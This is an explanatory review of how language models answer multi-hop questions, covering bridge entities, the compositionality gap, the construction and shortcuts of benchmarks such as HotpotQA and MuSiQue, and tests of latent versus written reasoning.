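# Multi-hop and relational questions in language models, and what external structure adds

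## What a multi-hop question asks of a language model

A multi-hop question is one whose answer depends on combining two or more separate facts. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, give the example "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" The answer combines the fact that Steven Spielberg directed the film with the fact that he was born in 1946. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers often test them with multi-hop questions because the questions are short and a computer can mark the answers. The intermediate step is also known in advance, so when a model answers wrongly, they can investigate fairly precisely where it went wrong.

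### The parts of the question

The vocabulary comes from databases of facts. An entity is a thing with a name, such as a film, a person or a city. A relation connects an entity to another entity, or to a value like a date. A triple records one such connection as (entity, relation, value). The Jaws question requires two triples, (Jaws, director, Steven Spielberg) and (Steven Spielberg, birth year, 1946). A knowledge graph stores many triples as a network, with entities as nodes and relations as labelled edges. Researchers most often generate their questions from Wikidata, the free database that accompanies Wikipedia. A hop is a step through one relation, so the Jaws question takes two hops.

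The question refers to Spielberg only as "the director of Jaws". He is the bridge entity, the unstated intermediate answer that links one hop to the next.

It helps to treat a relation as a function, as Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, do. Then director(Jaws) = Steven Spielberg, and the whole question asks for birth year(director(Jaws)). *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) extends the notation to any number of hops. Starting from an entity $e_0$, each relation produces the next item,

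$$e_{i+1} = r_i(e_i), \quad i = 0, \dots, k-1,$$

so that $e_k$ is the answer and everything strictly between $e_0$ and $e_k$ is a bridge. "Who was president of the United States in the year the director of Jaws was born?" has three hops and two bridges, Spielberg and 1946. The notation needs relations with a single value. Spielberg has several children, so "the child of the director of Jaws" picks out nobody in particular, and dataset builders tend to leave such relations out.

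Some questions called "multi-hop" are not chains. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "which came first, the telephone or flight?", which requires two dates and a comparison but has no bridge entity. The definitions below assume a chain.

### Where the facts are, and whether the model writes anything down

A language model can get a fact from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, or from its prompt, the text it receives along with the question. The weights don't store facts as readable records such as "Jaws, director, Spielberg", so the usual way to check whether a fact is there is to ask the model. In this literature, a model "knows" a fact if it answers the one-hop question correctly. If the fact is in the prompt, the model only has to read it. The model can't use a fact that is in neither place, such as one in a company's own files,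 until a search copies it into the prompt.

Researchers can vary where a model gets the facts while keeping the question the same. Detkov and colleagues compare three conditions, in which the facts are only in the model's weights, only in the prompt, or in both. The prompt-only condition uses invented names so that the model can't answer from memory.

A model asked when the director of *Jaws* was born can answer in two ways. In latent answering, it gives the answer without writing any intermediate steps, so any reasoning about Spielberg has to happen in the network's internal states. In a chain of thought, it first writes that Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws* and that he was born in 1946, then answers 1946. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, get the two kinds of answer by telling the model either to answer directly, with no text before or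 after, or to answer step by step. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, call latent answering implicit reasoning and chain of thought explicit reasoning.

Writing out the intermediate answer changes the task. Once the model has written "Spielberg", it predicts its next words from text that includes the name, and what remains is close to a one-hop question about Spielberg. Reasoning models write long chains of thought by default, and a score on multi-hop questions means little unless we know whether the model could write out intermediate steps.

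### Four jobs

Answering the Jaws question involves four jobs, and a model can fail at any of them.

- Knowing each fact. If the weights hold nothing about who directed Jaws, and the prompt is silent too, no amount of skill at combining will help.
- Finding it. The right fact has to come up for this wording of the question, out of everything in the weights, or out of a prompt that also contains distractors (plausible but irrelevant facts or passages).
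- Passing the bridge entity on. The result of the step from Jaws to Spielberg must be available to the step that follows.
- Applying the next relation. The model has to produce Spielberg's birth year, and not stop at Spielberg's name or give 1975, the year of the film.

People usually mean the last two jobs when they talk about "combining" facts. A model may do them in one latent pass or in written steps, and it can succeed at one but fail at the other. Yang and colleagues examine separately whether the network internally recalls the bridge entity when the prompt only describes it, and whether the network then uses its stored information about that entity.

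External structure is anything outside the model's weights that stores, links or executes relations for it. Different kinds take over different tasks from the model. Chain of thought also belongs in the comparison, although it adds no new facts.

| Aid | Jobs it takes over | Work left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Passing the bridge entity on, since the name now stands in the text | Knowing and finding both facts; applying both relations |
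| Dense retrieval, which fetches passages whose embedding vectors (numerical summaries of a text) lie close to that of the query | Supplying the facts; part of finding them | Picking out the right sentences and combining them |
| Graph retrieval, which fetches passages, triples or summaries by using links between entities or documents | Supplying the facts; finding them, including those for later hops | Reading what comes back and combining it |
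| Agentic search, a loop of searching, reading and searching again | Supplying the facts; much of finding them; passing the bridge on, inside the next query | Choosing each query; applying each relation to what it reads |
| Exact lookup, in which a program runs a query over a table or knowledge graph | All four, once the triples exist | Turning the question into a query |

Dense and graph retrieval differ at the later hop. Dense retrieval can find a page about Jaws because the Jaws question resembles it, but may miss a biography of Spielberg that gives his birth year, because the question doesn't name him. Graph retrieval can reach the biography by following a link from the film to its director. Exact lookup also combines the facts, so the model doesn't have to. But someone must first build the store, often by relation extraction (turning sentences into triples), and a wrong triple reliably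 produces a wrong answer.

A better score with an aid such as a knowledge graph is not by itself evidence that the model combines facts better. The graph might have supplied a fact the model lacked, or removed the need to search through distractors.

### The compositionality gap

To isolate the combining, researchers look only at questions whose single facts the model already gets right. The compositionality gap is the share of those questions on which the model nonetheless fails. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, trace the measure to a 2022 paper by Ofir Press and colleagues. If $N$ is the number of questions for which the model answers every single-fact question correctly, and $C$ is the number of those for which it also answers the combined question correctly, then

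$$\text{compositionality gap} = \frac{N - C}{N}.$$

Suppose a researcher asks a model 200 two-hop questions and also asks for each underlying fact separately. The model gets both facts right for 100 of the questions, and it answers 60 of those 100 two-hop questions correctly. The gap is (100 − 60)/100, or 40%. The calculation leaves out the other 100 questions, where the model missed at least one fact.

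If the model answers none of those remaining questions, its plain accuracy is 60 out of 200, or 30%. Suppose further training teaches it more facts, so that it knows both facts for 150 questions and answers 90 of them. Accuracy rises to 45%, but the gap is (150 − 90)/150, which is still 40%. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would not show that the model learned more facts without getting better at combining them.

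The size of the gap depends on the denominator. Dividing the 40 failures by all 200 questions would give 20%. Yu and colleagues describe the gap more loosely, as the drop from single-hop to multi-hop accuracy. If the model in the original example knew exactly one fact in each of the 100 excluded questions, it would have 300 of the 400 single facts right, or 75%, and the drop to 30% would be 45 points. The same run could therefore be reported as 40%, 20% or 45 points, depending on the definition. Some papers report the complement instead, which would be 60% here. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) measure "latent composability", the rate of correct combined answers, without written steps, among questions whose single facts the model knows.

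Even with the denominator fixed, the gap does not measure only failures to combine facts. Yu and colleagues object that a model may get a single fact right once but wrong when the wording changes, so they require consistent answers across several paraphrases before counting a question. If 20 of the 100 questions fail this check, and 16 of those are among the 40 wrong answers, the corrected gap is 24 out of 80, or 30%. Shortcuts can instead make the raw gap too small. A shortcut reaches the right answer by skipping a hop, for example through a memorised link between Jaws and 1946. If 20 of the original 60 correct answers came from shortcuts, removing those questions leaves 40 correct answers out of 80, and the gap grows to 50%. A raw gap of 40% could therefore be too high or too low, and we cannot determine which from the arithmetic alone.

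### Learned associations or intermediate steps

On one view, a model that answers "1946" has applied learned associations whose output resembles reasoning. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, bases this view on how models are trained. A language model maps a stretch of text to probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and training rewards it for matching the text it has seen. That objective doesn't require the model to give equivalent answers to logically equivalent prompts. On this account, outputs that look logical reflect regularities in the data. *Faith and Fate* (2023) made a similar proposal earlier, that models solve multi-step problems largely by matching pieces of the computation to pieces seen in training. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) compares the model to a student who has seen many worked examples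 and can handle a new problem in the same format.

Someone can hold this view without thinking that written steps change much. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), calls the process "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. Kambhampati compares the written steps to mumbling to oneself to jog the memory.

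The opposing view is that models carry out the intermediate steps, so that something in the network or in the written text represents Spielberg and the answer depends on it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) contrasts repeating a memorised answer with combining independent facts. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put it more bluntly when discussing a mathematical proof with Quanta Magazine: "the model is reasoning like a human would."

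One argument for this view is that the training objective leaves a network free to use intermediate steps, which can avoid storing the same facts repeatedly. Spielberg, for example, has directed dozens of films. A network that stored his birth year, birthplace and spouse separately for each film would repeat those facts dozens of times, while one that first identified him as the director would need to store each fact only once. Training a network to predict text well might therefore favour real intermediate steps, though whether it does in practice is an empirical question.

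The disagreement is partly about what counts as "reasoning". Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, argue that imitating the process of thinking out loud, and building on the result, is itself a form of reasoning, though a brittle one. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, question the contrast between reasoning and pattern matching because, on their account, everyday human reasoning also relies heavily on pattern matching. For multi-hop questions, one can ask more narrowly whether the answer depends on the bridge entity, and whether it would still do so for two facts the model had never encountered together. This may vary from question to question, and a network could even have both a memorised link from Jaws to 1946 and a working route through Spielberg.

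This matters in practice because if engineers correct a single fact in the weights, answers that the model derives from that fact should change too, while memorised answers will stay the same. It also matters for oversight. If models could combine facts only by writing out the steps, people overseeing them could hope to read the reasoning. Balesni and colleagues give this as their reason for studying the problem.

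### Tests that could separate the two views

The most direct check is to control for shortcuts. A page about Jaws may well mention Spielberg's year of birth, which puts "Jaws" and "1946" in the same training document. Yang, Kassner and colleagues try to keep only questions whose starting entity and answer never occur in the same document. They also exclude questions that a model can guess without the starting entity. For example, a model asked only "In what year was the director born?" might answer 1946 because it is a likely year. Companies rarely publish their training data, so the check for shared documents has to use other collections of text and may miss some shortcuts.

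Invented facts avoid that problem, since no model can have memorised an answer about people who do not exist. Balesni and colleagues train models on separate documents, one stating that Russ is married to Hay and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing, and then ask where Russ's spouse was born. If a model answers such questions correctly more often than it would by guessing, that is strong evidence that it combined the two facts. Failure is weaker evidence that it cannot combine facts, because the artificial set-up may be the cause. Balesni and colleagues warn that a model may handle facts from a short bout of extra training differently from facts it absorbed during its original training.

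Questions that combine facts in unfamiliar ways test how far a model's ability extends. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) define pattern matching in terms of substitution. Two fragments of input are equivalent if swapping one for the other leaves the result unchanged in the contexts that training provides. For example, if training shows the same birth year for "the director of Jaws" and "the director of E.T.", and also gives Cincinnati as the birthplace of the director of E.T., a learner could substitute one phrase for the other and correctly answer that the director of Jaws was born in Cincinnati, without having seen that combination. The inputs reachable by such substitutions form the "coverage" of the training data. Outside it, pattern matching in this sense offers no basis for a reliable answer, so success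 would require some other mechanism.

But one shared context is weak evidence. Oliver Stone was also born in 1946, but in New York. A learner that treated "the director of Platoon" as equivalent because of the year alone would place Stone's birth in Cincinnati. Chang and colleagues therefore make the required number of shared contexts adjustable in their definition.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, run a related test by training a small model from scratch on artificial facts. The model sees every fact individually, but only some facts appear in two-hop combinations. The researchers can then test it on new pairs in which both facts, only the first, only the second, or neither appeared in a combination during training. A model with a general ability to take two steps should handle all four cases. This much control requires a model far smaller and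 simpler than the ones people use.

Researchers can test directly whether a model uses the bridge by changing its representation of the intermediate answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give a model the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and replace its internal representation of Texas with that of California. If the model uses the state to find the answer, the answer should change from Austin to Sacramento. For the Jaws question, the same test would replace Spielberg with Martin Scorsese. A model that uses the bridge should then change its answer from 1946 to 1942, while one relying on a memorised link between film and year should still answer 1946. Zhang and colleagues use a companion test, in which they replace the representation of a bridge entity with another representation of the same entity, taken from a different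 fact. This should leave the answer unchanged.

Changing the bridge is a stricter test than detecting it, because a researcher may be able to read "Spielberg" from the network's internal states even when no later computation uses it. The same applies to a chain of thought, where the researcher can edit the name in the text and check whether the final answer changes to match.

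## How multi-hop benchmarks are built, and the shortcuts they leave open

Researchers who test multi-hop questions rely heavily on three public question sets: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. In their usual form, each question comes with ten or twenty short Wikipedia paragraphs. Two to four of these contain the needed facts, and the rest are distractors. The prompt therefore contains all the needed facts, but whether the model has to combine them depends on how the builders wrote the questions and chose the distractors.

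### How the three sets were made

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) built *HotpotQA* by showing paid online workers the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles, one of which links to the other, and asking them to write a question that needed both. One worker wrote "Which team does the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP play for?" The first paragraph names Buddy Hield as the most valuable player of that basketball tournament, and the second gives his team, the Sacramento Kings. Other questions compare two things of the same kind, such as two bands. Each of the 112,779 questions comes with eight added distractor paragraphs that share words with it. In a harder version, the system instead has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

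*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes how a program generated the 192,606 questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA by filling templates with pairs of linked triples from Wikidata. One example is "Who is the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter?" The bridge is his father, the 6th Earl, and the answer is the 5th Earl. For chains like this, the program required the first paragraph to mention the bridge but not the answer, and the second to mention the answer. But a paragraph can mention an entity without stating the relation. For example, an article that calls Rakel Dink head of the Hrant Dink Foundation doesn't say that she was married to Hrant Dink. Ho and colleagues tried to remove such cases, but still found eight mismatches when they checked 100 questions by hand.

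*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) joins one-hop questions from five older datasets. Two questions can be joined if the answer to one is a named entity that appears in the other. For example, "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" joins three questions: where he died (Belfast), which part of the UK Belfast is in (Northern Ireland), and what currency Northern Ireland uses (the pound sterling). Paid workers then wrote each chain as a single question. The dataset has 24,814 of these questions, each with two to four hops and accompanied by 20 paragraphs.

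### Exact match and F1

Papers usually report two scores. Exact match is 1 if the model's answer is the same string as the reference answer, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If $P$ is the share of words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference, and $R$ is the share of words in the reference that also occur in the model's answer, then

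$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If the reference is "Barack Obama" and the model answers "President Barack Obama", then $P$ is 2/3 and $R$ is 1, so F1 is 0.8 and exact match is 0. A benchmark's score is the average over its questions, multiplied by 100.

Exact match is often too strict. *π-CoT* (2025) describes a system that answered "Alachua County" where the reference was "Alachua". It also reports a HotpotQA reference answer that consists of a writer's full name, date of birth and pen name, which no sensible answer would match. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the alternative answers that MuSiQue supplies, which helps with cases like the first.

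F1 can score wrong answers too highly, and this matters more for multi-hop questions. In the Exeter question, a model that stops at the father answers "John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter". Five of those six words match the reference, so the answer gets an F1 of 0.83 without the second hop. Repeating the name in the question would get the same score.

### One-hop answers to two-hop questions

A question that describes two hops can sometimes be answered in one. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, discuss a HotpotQA question that asks for the former name of the animal protected by a nature reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The intended route goes from the paragraph about the reserve to the one about the bonobo, which gives its former name, the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal,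 so a reader can find the former name there without using the paragraph about the reserve.

Min and colleagues tested how often this works by training a version of BERT, an early Google language model, to read each paragraph separately and return the answer from the most promising one. The model couldn't combine information from different paragraphs, but it reached an F1 of 67 on HotpotQA, when the best systems scored about 70. It still reached 52 when they cut each question to five words, starting with the question word.

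People could also answer many bridge questions without seeing both supporting paragraphs. On 200 of these questions, graduate students scored 87.4 with all ten paragraphs. A second group, who saw the paragraph with the answer but not the other supporting paragraph, scored 82.1.

Min and colleagues then went through 100 bridge questions by hand.

| What they found | Questions |
|---|---|
| The question needs both hops | 27 |
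| The distractors are too weak, as with the bonobo | 35 |
| Part of the question is redundant | 26 |
| The question asks for only one fact | 8 |
| The reference answer is wrong or ambiguous | 4 |

One of the redundant questions asks which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures. The company had one founder, so the question can be answered without the shipbuilding clue.

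Yang and colleagues had estimated that only about 6% of HotpotQA's questions were single-hop. They counted a question as single-hop if it could be answered from one of its two supporting paragraphs, which seems to leave out questions answerable by elimination. That omission can't fully explain their lower estimate, because 34 of the 100 questions in the later study had one-hop answers regardless of the distractors. The two samples also differ, since Yang and colleagues included comparison questions, many of which need both paragraphs.

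Harder distractors helped less than one might hope. Min and colleagues chose distractor paragraphs that their one-paragraph model was most likely to draw a wrong answer from, and its F1 fell from 67 to 47. Retraining the model on questions with similar distractors raised its F1 to 60.

### How MuSiQue filters them out

Trivedi and colleagues begin by supposing that a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and can guess the last step without the earlier ones with probability $r$. Working through $k$ hops then succeeds with probability $p^k$, while guessing succeeds with probability $r$ however long the chain is, so a benchmark favours working through the chain only if $r < p^k$. With $p = 0.9$ and four hops, $p^k$ is about 0.66, so a model that can guess the last step 70% of the time would do better by skipping the first three.

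Their filter tries to keep $r$ small by testing pairs of one-hop questions before joining them. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the two questions, $a_1$ and $a_2$ their answers, and $M(q, C)$ the answer that a trained model gives to $q$ when it has the paragraphs $C$. A pair passes if

$$M(q_1, \varnothing) \neq a_1 \quad \text{and} \quad M(q_2^{\text{masked}}, C) \neq a_2.$$

The first condition removes pairs where the model can answer the first question without any paragraphs. In the second, "masked" means that the bridge entity is blanked out. For the last step of the Billy Giles chain, the model would get "What is the unit of currency in ___?" and ten paragraphs. If only one of them mentioned a currency, the model could answer "pound sterling" without the place name, and the filter would discard the pair. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed this filter.

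Trivedi and colleagues also kept one-hop questions used in the training set out of the test set, because the same one-hop question can appear in many chains. They drew the distractors from paragraphs that support other questions, because ordinary distractors are easy to spot. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, for example, a model that never saw the question could still pick out the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 92.

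These steps made a large difference. A one-paragraph model scored 64.8 on HotpotQA and 60.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but 32.0 on MuSiQue. Without the filter, its MuSiQue score rose to 59.2. With a random split into training and test questions, it rose to 85.1.

But the filter removed only questions whose answers Longformer, a small model from 2020, could guess. A newer model may well recall where Billy Giles died, or guess from his name that the currency is the pound.

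### A looser use of "multi-hop"

Other benchmarks, such as LoCoMo, which tests memory for long conversations, use the label "multi-hop" for questions that just need several pieces of evidence. In *PRISM*, Peng, Wan and colleagues (2026) built a memory system that follows links between facts. Switching off the link-following left its LoCoMo score unchanged at 0.831. To find out why, they annotated 50 of the 282 questions that LoCoMo labels multi-hop. Only 3 needed a bridge entity that the question doesn't name. In 36, every needed piece of the conversation shared a name or a topic word with the question, so an ordinary search could find it.

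With only 50 questions, the true share of bridge questions could be from about 2% to 17%, and even 17% would be low for a category called multi-hop. When Peng and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to write the answers, their system scored 0.890 on this category. That score is good evidence that the system can gather scattered facts, but very little evidence that it can follow a chain, because so few of the questions require it.

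### Three explanations of one correct answer

For the question "Who founded the company that distributed the film UHF?", the reference answer is Mike Medavoy, one of the founders of the distributor, Orion Pictures. Exact-match scoring would give no credit for Arthur Krim, another founder. A model that answers "Mike Medavoy" might have reached that answer in three ways.

The model may have memorised the answer, either as a link between UHF and Medavoy or as part of a copy of the benchmark in its training data. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) reports a model that gave this answer without being shown any paragraphs. The model may also have guessed from the type of answer, by picking the only founder in the paragraphs. Or it may have composed the answer, by finding that Orion distributed UHF and then looking for Orion's founder.

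The three explanations predict different results when a researcher changes the test.

| Change | Memorised | Guessed from type | Composed from the paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the paragraphs | Still Medavoy | No basis for an answer | No basis for an answer |
| Leave the film's name out of the question | Link to Medavoy lost | Still Medavoy | Can't identify the company |
| Add a second company and its founder | Still Medavoy | Could be either founder | Still Medavoy |
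| Give Orion an invented founder in the text | Still Medavoy | The invented founder | The invented founder |

Removing the paragraphs is the easiest test to run, but a correct answer without them doesn't prove that the model memorised the link. A model that knows who distributed UHF and who founded Orion could combine the two facts from memory and answer "Medavoy". That would be real composition, although it wouldn't show that the model can use the paragraphs.

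Language models can now answer some of these benchmarks' questions from memory alone. In 2021, a model that saw only the question scored an F1 of 4.6 on MuSiQue. *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection* (2026) reports an F1 of 13.1 for Qwen3-32B on MuSiQue and 23.0 on HotpotQA's bridge questions. In *Operadic consistency* (2026), the models tested answered between 15% and 38% of two-hop HotpotQA questions correctly without seeing any paragraphs.

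Some of this is ordinary knowledge of Wikipedia. Some may be contamination, meaning that the test questions and answers were in the training data. All three sets have been public for years. Their age can also lower scores. Buddy Hield left the Kings in 2022, so a model with up-to-date knowledge and no paragraphs would be marked wrong on the HotpotQA question.

Benchmark builders often drop questions that models can answer without the text. *RECON* (2026), a test of reasoning over long documents, dropped 190 of 1,604 questions this way. *ChainCheck* (2026) applies a similar filter to MuSiQue and notes that this reduces answering from memory but doesn't eliminate it, because the filter uses one model and others may have memorized different answers. A more thorough solution is to invent the facts, as PhantomWiki does by generating a new fictional world for each test.

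### Invented chains and planted wrong turns

Yun and colleagues combine the last two changes in the table. They keep MuSiQue's questions but have a language model replace every intermediate and final answer in the chain with an invented one, then rewrite the supporting paragraphs to match. In the rewritten paragraphs, for example, Billy Giles might die in an invented town, in an invented region with its own currency.

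Next they add one distractor chain for each hop, which leaves the correct chain at that point. For Giles, the first might start from the town where he was born and lead to another region and another currency. The second might follow the right town to the wrong region. Each false answer has the same type as the true one, so looking for "a currency" is no longer enough to find the answer.

With no paragraphs, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B both scored an exact match of zero, so memory is no use here. With the original supporting paragraphs, Gemini scored 59.1. Invented facts brought this down to 50.9, and distractor chains to 47.7. Qwen went from 35.0 to 24.8 to 19.3. (Elsewhere the paper gives Gemini's final score as 44.3, which is also what its scores by chain length average to, so the distractors may have cost it more than three points.)

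The invented facts lowered Qwen's performance more than the distractors did, and perhaps Gemini's too. Yun and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of overriding memorised facts. The original questions may also have been partly answerable from memory, or the rewriting may have left some paragraphs that no longer support the answer. A human score on the rewritten questions would help distinguish these explanations, but Yun and colleagues do not report one.

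Scores also fell as the chains got longer.

| Model and score | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, F1 | 52.8 | 47.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, exact match | 44.9 | 45.1 | 40.7 |

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra hops, because the number of distractor chains also rises, from two on two-hop questions to four on four-hop questions. The drop for Gemini is also surprisingly small. If each hop failed independently, its 44.9% accuracy on two-hop questions would imply about 67% per hop and about 20% on four-hop questions. Its four-hop score was twice that. Much of its error must come from something that doesn't grow with the number of hops, such as the wording of answers or faults in the rewritten text.

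*REALHOP* (2026) gives more direct evidence that planted chains mislead models. It also rebuilds MuSiQue questions with competing chains, and six older models fell from an average of 57.9% on the original questions to 18.2% on the rebuilt ones. The later models used in the main test did far better. Between 64% and 70% of their wrong answers were exactly the endpoint of a planted chain, so when they failed, they had usually followed the wrong chain to its end. These errors made up 11% to 20% of all their answers, which implies that they got roughly 70% to 85% of the questions right.

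### Scoring each step

A final answer alone doesn't show which step a model got wrong. Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 967 four-hop questions for *Omanic* and recorded the answer to each step. One question asks who wrote the play *Candida* (Bernard Shaw), then which country he came from (Ireland). Separately, it asks how many three-person committees can be formed from seven people (35). The last step combines these results by asking which Irish party was founded 35 years before 1968 (Fine Gael).

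They asked each step separately, as a multiple-choice question with the correct earlier answers filled in. GPT-5.4, writing out its reasoning, got 93.8%, 95.7% and 92.7% on the first three steps and 79.6% on the fourth. Mistakes carried forward can't explain the drop, since the earlier answers were supplied. When models answered directly and had to use their own earlier answers, the error rate on the last step was 33.0%, only 4.7 points higher than with the correct answers supplied. The last step seems to be hard mainly because of what it asks, since finding a party from its founding date is harder than naming the author of a play.

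The step scores also give a rough measure of the compositionality gap. On questions where models got all four single steps right, they answered the full question correctly only about 60% of the time without chain of thought. Chain of thought raised that by 21.9 points, but it gave no improvement on questions where models got three of the steps wrong.

Omanic also shows how much the answer format can affect scores. With chain of thought, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right option 73.1% of the time but scored only 14.8% on exact match when it wrote its own answer. Multiple choice allows guessing and elimination, and exact match counts correct answers as wrong if they are worded differently from the reference, so neither score measures reasoning alone.

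### Reading a high score

Published scores on the older benchmarks lag behind the release of new models. Yun and colleagues, writing in July 2026, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025. The best models of late 2026 may well do better. The table compares the F1 scores from Yun and colleagues with those that Trivedi and colleagues measured for people and for a one-paragraph model.

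| Benchmark | One-paragraph model, 2021 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 64.8 | 80.4 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 60.1 | 77.9 | 82.9 | 83.2 |
| MuSiQue | 32.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 | 78.0 |
| CRiT-QA | not tested | 49.0 | 53.9 | not tested |

On the three older sets, Gemini scores within about four points of people, who score well below 100. There is little room left to improve, and some of the remaining errors come from faulty reference answers and differences in wording. A model that scored 95 on HotpotQA might have learned the dataset's quirks or memorized its answers.

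The first column matters more for interpreting the scores. On HotpotQA, a weak model that couldn't connect two paragraphs scored within 17 points of Gemini, so a score of 80 is poor evidence of multi-hop reasoning. On MuSiQue the gap is 42 points, which is much harder to explain unless Gemini combined some facts. But Gemini's 74.0 on MuSiQue is identical to the score Yun and colleagues report for supporting paragraphs alone. If both scores come from the same run, Gemini's score reflects combining facts it was given, without having to find them among MuSiQue's distractors.

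## Combining remembered facts without written steps

MuSiQue and similar benchmarks put the needed facts in the prompt. If a researcher removes those paragraphs and forbids written steps, the model has to recall the facts from its weights and combine them before it starts to answer. Scores then range from almost zero to more than 80%, sometimes for the same model. Much of that spread depends on which facts the questions use and how the model learned them.

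### Larger models, more facts, the same gap

In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, Press, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on Compositional Celebrities, a set of 8,693 questions of 17 kinds. Each question names a celebrity and asks for a fact about the person's country or year of birth, such as the country's calling code or the winner of that year's Nobel Prize in Literature. The questions were designed to combine facts that a model had probably not seen together. For example, few pages give both a singer's country of birth and that country's calling code, though many give one or the other.

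As the models grew, their accuracy on single facts rose faster than their accuracy on two-hop questions, so the compositionality gap did not shrink. Larger models recalled more facts but were no better at combining them. Writing out the steps narrowed the gap, as did "self-ask", a format in which the model writes and answers its own follow-up questions.

The facts appeared together more often than Press and colleagues had assumed. Yang and colleagues, who later built a test without shortcuts, searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, and found the celebrity and the answer in the same document for 85% of the questions. The figure was 100% for questions about capitals and 21% for questions about a country's name in Urdu.

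The 85% figure probably overstates the problem. The figure was 100% for questions about a country's rounded latitude, where the answer is a number like 23 that appears on many pages for unrelated reasons. Shortcuts still probably made the measured gap too small, but they cast less doubt on the finding about model size. Larger models memorise more, so shortcuts should have narrowed the measured gap as models grew, but it did not narrow.

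### Countries and years as bridges

To build their own test, SOCRATES, Yang and colleagues started with about 100,000 two-hop chains from Wikidata. They dropped every chain whose first entity and answer appear together in any of 4.8 billion documents from six public training collections. About 32,000 chains remained, most with a year as the bridge, so they removed many of those and kept 7,232 chains in total.

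They also looked for shortcuts that a search for shared documents would miss. Scarlett Johansson was born in 1984, when the United States hosted the Summer Olympics. A model asked which country hosted the Games in the year she was born could answer correctly from her nationality alone, so they removed questions where the host country matches the person's nationality. They removed the University of Washington from questions about a university's country because its name suggests the country. To find other such names, they asked two language models to guess the country from the name alone. When scoring, they excluded any response in which the model wrote the bridge before the answer.

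They tested 41 models. These are the shares of questions that the two best models answered correctly, among those where they knew both facts:

| Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Bridge is a country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Bridge is a year | 6.7% | 5.7% |

The overall figure is close to the year figure because 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge. Only 166 have a country as the bridge, and a question counts only if the model can recall both facts, so each model's country score is based on roughly a hundred questions. That is enough to show a large difference from the year questions, but not to rank the two models. The same models would have scored very high on latent answering if most of the questions had been country questions.

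The safeguards made a big difference. On the same mix of question types without them, the average score was about three times as high.

Leftover shortcuts don't seem to explain why the type of bridge matters so much. Yang and colleagues ran the country questions through Google Search and removed those where the first entity and the answer appeared together on any page. This lowered the scores by only 3% in relative terms for the five models with enough questions left. Missing knowledge doesn't explain it either, because the scores cover only questions where the model can recall both facts, and GPT-4o got 92.8% of such questions right when it could write out its steps. The number of possible bridges also seems an unlikely explanation, since there are about 200 countries and a comparable number of plausible birth years.

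Yang and colleagues suggest that models see facts linked by a country together more often during training than facts linked by a year. An article about a university in Manila may well mention something else about the Philippines, but an article about a singer born in 1954 rarely mentions who won that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry. They present this as speculation, and their test can't confirm it.

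The test also changes the second relation along with the bridge. Country bridges lead to anthems and country codes, while year bridges lead to prizewinners and host cities, so part of the difference may come from the second relation. There is some evidence of trouble at the first hop too, since researchers could read a country from one small model's internal states more often than a year. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to work out the birth year silently before answering did not help, and it scored 6.1%.

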